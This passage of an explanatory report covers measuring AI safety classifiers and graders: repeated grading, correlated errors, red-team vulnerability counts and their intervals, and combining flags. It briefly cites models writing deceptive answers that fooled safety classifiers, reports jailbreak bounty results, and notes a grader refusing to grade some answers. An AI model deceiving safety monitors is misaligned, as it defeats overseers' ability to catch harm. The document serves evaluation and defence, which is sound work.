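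| Sample a new answer | Prompt, grader | The model gives such answers to this prompt repeatedly | The grader misjudges most answers to this prompt |
| Send a new prompt | Grader, and often the tester and the request | The weakness is not limited to one wording | The grader misjudges a whole style or topic |

### Grading the same answer again

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often a grader gave different results for the same answer. Their grader was a language model that scored answers against a rubric, with random sampling turned off. Across 6,474 pairs of identical calls, the rubric score differed in 17.6% of pairs and the breach label in 4.7%. They therefore graded each distinct answer five times and used the majority label.

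Repeated grading removes some of this random variation, but it can't remove consistent mistakes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders use the same rubric to label the same 900 answers from one model. The share labelled as breaches ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. When each of the three smallest graders labelled every answer three times and its majority label was used, its breach count changed by at most three answers.

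Those three graders mostly erred by missing breaches, so repeated grading can preserve false negatives as well as false positives. On 900 answers from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B recorded no breaches, while the reference grader recorded 128. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, mainly because both identified plain refusals. Bin Safi doesn't treat the reference grader as correct, but human labels on a small sample implied an even higher breach rate of about 28%.

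A second grader from a different developer provides a better check. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two graders on three sets of 120 answers, the graders agreed on 78% to 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.59, usually described as fair to moderate. On answers from Llama-2, which refuses more often, agreement rose to 90% to 93%, mostly because of obvious refusals, but kappa was still only 0.43 to 0.52.

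The first grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and the second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be breaches. Counting the ungraded answers as safe would have lowered the attack's measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points against most of the safeguards.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader's five votes had split on 341 of these answers, and the annotator agreed with the majority on 56% of them, no better than chance (kappa 0.01). The annotator also labelled a random sample of 80 answers with five identical votes and agreed with the grader on 63 of them (79%, 95% confidence interval 69% to 86%). Unanimity was therefore informative, but the annotator disagreed with roughly one unanimous label in five.

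The 79% is the agreement rate across all 80 answers, not a PPV. Of these answers, 40 had unanimous "breach" labels and 40 had unanimous "no breach" labels. If all 17 disagreements were about recorded breaches, only 23 of those 40 would be true, a PPV of 58%; if none were, the PPV would be 100%. The sample was also small, and its only annotator repeated their earlier label on 93% of the answers relabelled later.

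Alotaibi and Ahmed report a precision of 85% for the full sample of 618 answers, in which the annotator confirmed 342 of 402 recorded breaches. But the annotator considered 80% of the sample harmful, so random labels would have had a precision of 80%. The counts imply a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 48%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If 1% of answers were harmful, those error rates would give a PPV of 1.4%. This is too low for ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly answers that were difficult for the grader.

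Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. They calculated the correlation between repeated verdicts separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that true differences between the two groups wouldn't inflate it. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For estimating an error rate, ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

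If a harm grader's repeated verdicts on safe answers had a correlation of at least 0.5, a second positive could at most double the odds that a breach was real. At a correlation of 0.93, a second positive would raise the odds by no more than 8%. The task here was checking answers rather than judging harm, so the correlation for harm graders could differ.

Consistent votes can also mislead anyone estimating a grader's accuracy without correct labels. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that assumes conditional independence. In all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and test set, it underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% interval for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. Ten identical votes raised the model's estimate of accuracy, even though the grader was often repeating the same mistake.

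### Sampling a new answer to the same prompt

Sampling again tests the model as well as the grader. If a second answer is also harmful, the model's behaviour is at least repeatable. If the second answer is safe, the first breach may still have been real, because a model that usually answers a prompt safely can occasionally answer it harmfully. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of answers changed on a second run even with random sampling turned off, because small differences in how the computer grouped its calculations changed some words.

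A grader's mistakes on different answers to the same prompt may be correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) tests this in mathematics, where an automatic checker compares a model's answers with the known solution. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 problems eight times. The checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.530, so eight answers gave about as much information about its error rate as 1.70 independent ones.

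Xin's result doesn't establish why the errors cluster. Pooling easy and hard problems could produce the correlation by itself. The form of the answer may also matter, since the correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for those with square roots. Xin doesn't try to separate form from difficulty. Under either explanation, a tester who multiplies average error rates would miscalculate the chance of repeated errors.

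Suppose a harm grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors on two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.53. It would wrongly flag both answers about 0.53% of the time, rather than the 0.01% expected if the errors were independent. The correlation figure comes from mathematics, but harm graders could plausibly have the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work in which models wrote deceptive, harmful-sounding answers that fooled safety classifiers. A model that does this once may well do it again on the same prompt.

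Sampling many times can reveal breaches that one answer would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was recorded as a breach for 1.6% of the requests. When the model was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, at least one answer was recorded as a breach for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

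With so many samples, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would record at least one breach on 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the grader's false positive rate was lower, because a uniform rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced recorded breaches on more than 17.9% of requests. A rate that low can't explain the 74.0% for Llama, but the grader could have wrongly flagged safe answers more often for Llama than for Olmo.

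The false positive rate can also vary between prompts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the breaches one grader recorded on the 20 hardest prompts were false positives.

Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper way to estimate how often a model breaches on a given prompt. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples will contain no breach 95% of the time. They instead sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

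estimated breach rate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model) × label.

The grader labels each answer 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a breach. With this method, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Across the benchmarks, importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

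Importance sampling corrects for the altered model but not for the grader's errors. Both methods use the grader's labels, so agreement between their estimates doesn't show that the recorded breaches are real. A person would still need to check a sample of the breaches, especially those with the largest weights, because one false positive with a large weight could dominate the estimate.

### Sending a new prompt

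Trying a new prompt tests whether a weakness extends beyond one wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to attack the model, could change its breach rate by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate of one prompt's breach rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses breach rates on individual prompts to forecast how often rare behaviour will appear across many more prompts. One experiment sampled 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when few prompts had shown the behaviour, and counted the answers containing a keyword specific to a dangerous substance. This grader is crude because a safe answer could contain the same keyword, and any such errors would carry over into the forecast.

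Success in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment depended heavily on the request, so new prompts add less evidence when they repeat the same request. Results from ten prompts for one easy request mostly show that the request is easy.

Repeated probes may also lead the grader into the same error. Bin Safi found that some graders missed nearly all the breaches in answers written in certain styles, because the style looked like an evasion. A tester who varied the wording but kept the style would get the same error each time. The best confirmation comes from changing both the request and the style, and having someone who hasn't seen the first verdict grade the answers.

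### Counting rare breaches

Even if every recorded breach is real, a handful gives only a rough estimate of the breach rate. Cunningham and colleagues report how many "high-risk vulnerabilities" red-teamers found in four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to at least six of eight target questions and each of those answers earned at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards.

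Requiring six successes protects against isolated grading errors. If the grader wrongly passed 10% of inadequate answers, independently for each question, an attack that never worked would reach six passes about once in 43,000 tries. But an attack may make all its answers look more detailed than they are, and the grader could then pass most of them.

The last column of the table gives exact 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that vulnerabilities occur independently at a constant rate per query.

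| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Activation probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

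For a count of one, the lower limit is the expected number μ that gives a 2.5% chance of one or more vulnerabilities, so 1 − e^−μ = 0.025 and μ = 0.025. The upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of one or fewer, so e^−μ(1 + μ) = 0.025 and μ = 5.57. Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives the interval in the last row.

The last system has the lowest observed rate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but its interval overlaps all the others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so a direct comparison is better. The first and last systems together had 14 vulnerabilities, and the last received 22% of their combined queries. If their true rates were equal, the last would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. Comparing the last system with the two-classifier cascade in the same way gives about 51%. The counts are therefore compatible with a real improvement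 but don't clearly establish one.

The tests also changed between systems. Before testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions with their rubrics, and changed the rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, although no attack in the programme had answered all eight questions. A count therefore depends on the testers and the help they have, as well as on the system.

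### Why one tester's queries are not independent trials

The Poisson intervals are probably too narrow, because red-teamers learn as they go. A tester who gets a partial answer will refine the same approach, and one with a poor idea may send hundreds of useless variations on it. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last result, has run one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial would start with a different person and no shared information.

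The formula for effective votes in a panel of judges also corrects for this kind of clustering. Its denominator is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to a 1965 work by Kish. If *N* queries come in clusters of *m*, such as all the queries from one tester, then

effective number of queries = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

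Here *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if the outcomes of one tester's queries are no more alike than those of queries from different testers, and 1 if each tester's queries all have the same outcome.

Suppose the 198,000 queries came from 396 testers who sent 500 each, with an *r* of 0.05. The denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95, so the effective number of queries is about 7,600. A confidence interval for the share of successful queries would be about five times as wide as one that ignored the clustering.

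An *r* of 0.05 is substantial when success is rare. If one of a tester's queries succeeds, about 5% of that tester's other queries also succeed, or 25 of the remaining 499, which is plausible for someone who keeps using a working jailbreak. At an *r* of 0.001, the effective number would be about 132,000. The total number of queries is therefore a poor guide to precision unless *r* and the cluster sizes are also known.

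The correction doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's counts, because a vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to several questions, not a single successful query. Vulnerabilities can still cluster if a few skilled testers find most of them. Because the design effect only approximates the change in variance, Kaur also warns against putting an effective number such as 7,600 into an exact interval formula, and recommends a model that includes the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

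A simpler option is to count testers instead of queries. If one of the 396 testers in the example found a vulnerability, the exact 95% interval for the share of testers who would succeed runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.4%. This estimates the chance that a tester succeeds within 500 queries, which may also be more useful than a rate per query.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one set of results with 5,200 graded answers clustered in only eight groups of prompts. The study calculates its statistics across the groups because treating each answer as independent would leave the estimate unchanged but make it look far more precise.

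Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

A failed campaign is informative only if a similar campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaches 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breached 85% of acceptable models instead, a failure would divide those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate the breach rate for unsafe models by running the same campaign against a model they already know to be unsafe, but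 Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

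## Measuring and raising predictive value after several flags

An operator can estimate the PPV after several flags by having people label a random sample of the requests that every classifier flagged. The share they label harmful is the estimate, so the operator doesn't need to know the prevalence, the sensitivities or φ.

### Labelling a random sample

Twenty labels can be enough to show that most flags are right. If people judge 18 of 20 double-flagged requests harmful, the exact 95% interval for the PPV runs from 68% to 99%. If they judge none of 100 harmful, it runs from 0% to 3.6%. A single label narrows the estimate very little. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* had only one checked item for one category of AI security incident, and the 90% interval for the classifier's precision in that category ran from 3% to 78%.

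Collecting requests that get both flags can take longer than labelling them. In the running example, only about nine requests in a million get both flags if errors are independent, so collecting 20 would take about 2.2 million requests.

The sample has to be random, but requests can have different chances of selection if the operator knows those chances. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content. Pinterest picks items with high risk scores more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. For the same number of labels, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. The scores needn't be accurate. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains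 for a similar design, the estimate is valid because items are drawn at random within each group of scores.

Suppose 309 requests have two flags, as when φ is 0.3. The operator labels the 20 with the highest scores and a random 40 of the other 289, and finds eight harmful requests in the first group and none in the second. The estimated PPV is 8/309, or 2.6%. Dividing eight by the 60 labelled requests would give 13%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents high-scoring requests. Finding no harmful requests in the random 40 is still consistent with about 25 among the 289, so the PPV could be as high as 11%.

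In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers judged that 83.7% of the posts labelled by the social network Bluesky's moderation system were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. The label therefore raised the odds that a post was unsafe about 185-fold. At a prevalence of ten in a million, the same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of 0.2%.

Labellers shouldn't see the flags, because they may defer to them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), people checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes in how the ads showed the product. One reviewer marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with an AI judge's findings on screen, but in 19% of the same scenes two weeks later with the findings hidden. The researchers can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct, since the findings may have drawn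 the reviewer's attention to real defects as well as false ones.

A language model can label far more cheaply than people, but its own errors then enter the estimate. If it catches a share *r* of harmful requests and wrongly labels a share *g* of benign ones harmful, the corrected figure is

PPV = (share labelled harmful − *g*) / (*r* − *g*).

If the model labels 40% of double-flagged requests harmful, with *r* at 90% and *g* at 20%, the PPV is 29%. The operator has to measure *g* on benign requests with two flags, because these are harder to label than ordinary ones. A *g* of 2%, measured on easier requests, would give a PPV of 43%. More machine labels can't fix this mistake. In simulated audits of online comments, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that intervals from one method of calibrating machine labels contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 human labels but in only 5% with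 8,000, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

### Running the second classifier on known false positives

The other direct measurement is the conditional false positive rate. The operator runs the second classifier on benign requests that the first one flagged and calculates the share it also flags. A PPV of 50% in the running example requires that share to be at most about 0.8%.

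If the second classifier flags none of *n* false positives from the first, the one-sided 95% upper limit for its flag rate on such items is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. An upper limit of 0.008 therefore requires about 375 false positives. If the first classifier's false positive rate is 0.1%, finding that many takes about 375,000 benign requests. The table repeats the calculation for other targets. Its last column gives the chance that an independent second classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag none of the items.

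| Target PPV | Highest conditional rate | False positives needed, none flagged again | Benign requests needed | Chance an independent classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2% | 94 | 94,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 375 | 375,000 | 69% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 1.5 million | 22% |
| 89% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 million | 5% |

Even an independent second classifier would fail the 375-item test almost a third of the time. A test of about 600 items that allows one flag from the second classifier sets nearly the same limit, and an independent classifier would pass it 88% of the time.

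Ordinary benchmarks can't show that two classifiers rarely share false positives. A set of 5,000 benign prompts would yield only about five false positives. Prompts written to look dangerous would yield more, but in a different mix from live traffic. Strong correlation is much easier to detect. If φ is 0.3, there is a 97% chance that the second classifier will flag at least one of ten false positives from the first, and finding ten takes only about 10,000 requests.

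For a company with live traffic, the labelling is manageable. In the example, more than 99% of the first classifier's flags are false, so about 380 flagged requests would contain 375 benign ones and three or four harmful ones. If a labeller labelled a harmful request benign, the second classifier would probably flag it, and that one mistake could make the pair fail. A second labeller should therefore check the requests that both classifiers flag.

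### Estimating error rates without true labels

Medical researchers often have no perfect test to compare with, so they use latent-class models, which treat the true condition as hidden and estimate the error rates and prevalence that best explain the pattern of results. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both in two populations with different prevalences. The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a false positive rate for each test and a prevalence for each population. The four possible pairs of results give three independent proportions in each population, so there are six equations.

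Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The model's estimates of prevalence were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Its estimated miss rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% measured in patients with proven tuberculosis.

The method assumes that the two tests' errors are conditionally independent, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests for one disease don't fit that description well. The comparison with proven patients also covered only missed cases, so it couldn't reveal false positives that the tests shared.

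For misuse classifiers, this assumption can make the estimated PPV far too high. Suppose the two classifiers in the running example have a φ of 0.3 among benign requests and are applied to two streams of traffic, one with 10 harmful requests per million and the other with 100. Hui and Walter's equations give the correct sensitivity, 90%, and a false positive rate of 0.067%, which is a third too low. But they give prevalences of 381 and 471 per million, and a PPV after two flags in the first stream of 99.9%, when the true PPV is 2.6%. Independent errors would almost never produce the 300 shared false positives per million, so the model counts them as harmful requests.

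Six unknowns can match six proportions exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the tests are conditionally independent. Adding tests allows some checking of the fit, but the usual checks work badly. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which had correlated results among diseased people. Standard checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests as correlated 50% to 65% of the time.

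Newer models let errors depend on each other. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) gave each simulated person a hidden trait that could make several tests go wrong together, including in people without the disease. They found that allowing for such dependence reduced precision only a little, and they recommend it even when researchers doubt that the dependence exists. But half of the simulated people had the disease, and the models assumed that one of the five tests was independent of the rest. Before fitting such a model, an operator would have to know that one classifier was independent of the others.

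That knowledge has to come from how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bacterial disease in sheep and goats, allows for dependence between two antibody tests because they measure the same biological process, and treats them as independent of tests that detect the bacterium itself. Two classifiers that read the same text are more like the two antibody tests.

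### Certifying that shared errors exist

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove a minimum level of shared error between models without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. The "consistency floor" is the fraction of pairs on which this happens.

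In the paper's illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The floor counts only those six, because in the other four both models reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. Across three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false, while the floor was 2% to 11%. The floor was lower for classifiers trained on the models' activations, because those classifiers contradicted themselves less often.

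An operator could try to detect shared errors in language-model judges by asking each judge, in separate calls, whether a request is harmful and whether it is harmless. If two judges answer yes to both questions, they share an error, but the contradiction doesn't show whether the request is harmful. The test also misses errors that both judges make consistently, such as calling a nurse's question about doses harmful.

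Gorbett and colleagues also tried to rank the agreed claims by how likely they were to be false. With labels from the same dataset, their best detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to about 65%, and in some cases below the 50% expected from guessing. A simpler method, which needed no further labels, ranked claims by how close the less confident classifier's score was to its cut-off. In the top tenth of that list, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random. Such a ranking helps reviewers find errors, but the share of errors at the top of the list isn't an estimate of the PPV.

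### The baseline is a stricter cut-off

Requiring a second flag removes false positives, but so does raising the first classifier's cut-off. A second classifier is worth adding only if it leaves fewer false positives than the stricter cut-off does at the same sensitivity.

Suppose the first classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and benign requests. If it catches 90% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two averages are 4.37 standard deviations apart. Requiring two flags cuts sensitivity to 81% if the detections are independent. Raising the first classifier's cut-off until it alone has 81% sensitivity lowers its false positive rate to 0.024%. It then wrongly flags about 238 requests in a million, for a PPV of 3.3%.

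If two classifiers' false positives are correlated with a φ of 0.3, requiring both flags leaves 301 false positives and a PPV of 2.6%, which is lower than one classifier achieves with a stricter cut-off. Adding the second classifier gives a higher PPV than the stricter cut-off only if φ is below about 0.24. The result also depends on how correlated the classifiers' detections of harmful requests are. If those also have a φ of 0.3, the pair catches 83.7% of harmful requests. One classifier at that sensitivity would have about 350 false positives, slightly more than the pair.

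A stricter cut-off can miss much more harm when a classifier separates the two groups less well. At its usual setting, Agarwaal and colleagues' product judge caught nearly all defects, and 46% of its flags were right. A stricter setting raised that share to 71% but caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes.

Comparing methods at equal sensitivity requires a sample of harmful requests that wasn't selected by the classifiers. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that doctors usually confirm a disease only in people with at least one positive result. An audit of flagged requests similarly misses harmful requests that no classifier flagged. Operators can use red-team attacks instead, if these resemble real attacks.

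### Changing what the second stage knows

A second test of a different kind helps if its false positives have different causes, for example because it also uses the rest of the conversation. It adds computing and delay, and may reduce privacy. A different design is not enough by itself: Yang's text rules and language-model judge missed different attacks but flagged the same benign commands.

Separating the training data may achieve less. Gorbett and colleagues retrained pairs of activation classifiers on separate halves of their data. The average error correlation fell by 0.043 with one training method and didn't fall at all with the other. Both halves came from the same datasets, so using data from independent sources might lower the correlation more.

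Another remedy is to train the second stage on the first stage's false positives. Benign requests that look dangerous are rare in ordinary traffic but make up almost all of what the second stage receives in deployment, so training on them helps it learn to distinguish them from real misuse. If this halved the conditional false positive rate from 30% to 15%, the PPV in the example would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. Reaching 50% would require cutting the original rate by a factor of about 37.

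There is little published evidence on how large a reduction to expect. Dobi and colleagues describe the closest practice, in which Pinterest uses expert-confirmed false detections to improve an AI labeller's instructions, but they don't isolate the effect. Harmful examples are also scarce. A million requests supply about 1,000 false positives and nine true ones, so the second stage could learn to clear anything that resembles the false positives, including a disguised attack. The operator needs fresh false positives to test the PPV and fresh attacks to test the sensitivity.

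### Combining the scores

Counting flags treats a score just above the cut-off like one far above it. A joint likelihood ratio uses both scores:

joint ratio = P(both scores | harmful) / P(both scores | benign).

Because it compares pairs of scores, it takes account of how often the classifiers give high scores to the same benign request. There is a simple formula if both classifiers are equally accurate and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and the same correlation ρ in both groups:

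log of joint ratio = (log of first ratio + log of second ratio) / (1 + ρ).

The evidence from two scores adds up in full when ρ is 0, but two equal scores provide no more evidence than one when ρ is 1. Suppose each score alone has a likelihood ratio of 900. When ρ is 0, the joint ratio is their product, 810,000, which gives a PPV of 89%. Raising ρ to 0.5 reduces the joint ratio to about 8,700 and the PPV to 8%.

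The formula's accuracy depends on the normal model, which underestimated shared extreme results in the thyroid tests. An operator can instead treat the combined score as a single new classifier and measure its errors on labelled requests. This requires as much benign traffic as measuring any other classifier with an equally low false positive rate.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) combines two scores to detect jailbreaks that develop over several messages. It uses malicious conversations to set its cut-off so that the probability of stopping an attack before the model answers is at least a chosen value. This guarantees a minimum sensitivity but not a minimum PPV. Better weights also can't supply information that the classifiers lack. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting the judges by accuracy and fitting a latent-class model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent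 judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

### Predicting a guardrail's errors

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict on a given text is correct. The method is intended for services where privacy rules stop people from reading the traffic. They trained each predictor on 12 public datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this until they had used every dataset as the test set.

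GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt was the best at predicting whether a guardrail's verdict was right. The weakest of the three guardrails was right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 judged 84% of its verdicts correctly. The gains for the other two were at most 11 and 14 percentage points. Smaller fine-tuned models gave uneven results, and one of them did slightly worse for two guardrails than trusting every verdict.

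These gains may not carry over to false flags. The guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful items but flagged only 6% to 10% of benign ones, so a predictor could do well mainly by spotting the misses. The predictors' probabilities were also unreliable on new data. Even the best calibrated predictor's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so adding up its probabilities wouldn't give a usable PPV. Faulkner and colleagues recommend ranking verdicts instead and sending the doubtful ones to a stronger check.

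A model that reads a flagged request and predicts whether the flag is wrong is a second classifier. It can make the same mistakes as the first, so it needs the same test on known false positives.

### Adding up flags that depend on each other

E-values let statisticians accumulate evidence that stays valid when the results depend on each other. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, and compares it to the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a payoff of at least *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*.

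A likelihood ratio is an e-value for the hypothesis that a request is benign. In the running example, the ratio is 900 for a flag and about 0.1 for no flag. A benign request gets a flag one time in 1,000, so the average ratio for benign requests is 0.001 × 900 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 1.

Multiplying two e-values amounts to staking the winnings of the first bet on the second. That is valid for independent results, but independence isn't necessary. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the weaker condition, that each new e-value must average at most 1 given the earlier ones:

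E[*E*ₖ | *E*₁, …, *E*ₖ₋₁] ≤ 1.

The operator must therefore calibrate each new flag on benign requests with the same earlier results. At a φ of 0.3, the second classifier flags 30.1% of the benign requests that already have a flag. An e-value of 900 for the second flag would average about 271 on those requests instead of 1. The correct e-value is 0.9/0.301, or 3.0, the same likelihood ratio as before. E-values make clear which rate the operator still has to measure.

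Without that rate, the operator can average the e-values, which Vovk and Wang prove is valid under any dependence. The average of 900 and 900 is 900, so two flags count for no more than one. Vovk and Wang also prove that no other method that treats the e-values alike does better in general.

An e-value of 900 limits the share of benign requests that reach this level to 1 in 900, which still allows about 1,100 in a million, but it doesn't give the PPV.

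E-values are useful for monitoring accounts because the operator can check their running product after every request. If each e-value meets the condition, the chance that a benign user's product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however many requests the operator checks. But the condition must hold for every kind of benign user. A test calibrated to the average user's false positive rate of 0.1% would multiply the product for the chemist, whose rate is 26%, by about 234 per question on average. Calibrating it to the chemist reduces the e-value of a flag from 900 to about 3.5. Even 3.5 is too high if the chemist keeps asking the same question, because each flag then makes the next one more likely.

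Methods that add up scores over a conversation have the same weakness. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each turn's risk score into log odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and raises an alarm when the running total is high enough. A benign user whose subject always scores above that average will eventually set off the alarm. Leong monitored safety classifiers with a betting test. He notes that its guarantee requires the true benign average given the past, which he could only estimate. Another detector in his study raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until he recalibrated it.

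### Human review and the written policy

Blinded human review could also serve as a second stage. People seem to share fewer errors with each other than language models do. On the three language datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while the models provided 2.2 to 2.5. That comparison doesn't show how often people and models make the same mistake.

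Hiding the flags can make reviewers less attentive. When Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewer checked 60 advertisements blind, the share of scenes marked as wrong fell from 25% in the first third to 12% in the last, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same reviewer's marks held steady with the findings on screen. This was one person, but the decline is a reason to keep blind sessions short and mix in known harmful requests to check that reviewers still catch them. Blind reviews took a median of 2.9 minutes. At that pace, reading the 1,009 requests with one flag would take about 49 hours, and reading the 309 with two flags about 15.

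A more serious objection is that reviewers usually work from the same written policy used to train the classifiers. If the policy forbids all questions about toxic doses, the developer will label a nurse's question as harmful in the training data, and a reviewer who follows the policy correctly will do the same. The PPV measured in the audit will then be high, and blinding won't help, because the reviewer would make the same error without seeing the flag.

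Pinterest accepts this by design. Dobi and colleagues define a violation by the written policy and treat borderline content just outside it as an error. Experts also study the widely viewed violations that keep recurring and decide whether each reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a false detection. Their review can reveal a flaw in the policy only if they are free to disagree with it.

An operator can ask reviewers separately whether a request breaks the policy and whether answering it would help someone cause serious harm. People who know the subject but didn't write the policy, such as working chemists, are better placed to answer the second question. If reviewers find that 80 of 100 double-flagged requests break the policy but that answering only 30 would help someone cause serious harm, the PPV is 80% for violations and 30% for harm. Adding classifiers trained on the same policy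 could raise the first figure without changing the second.
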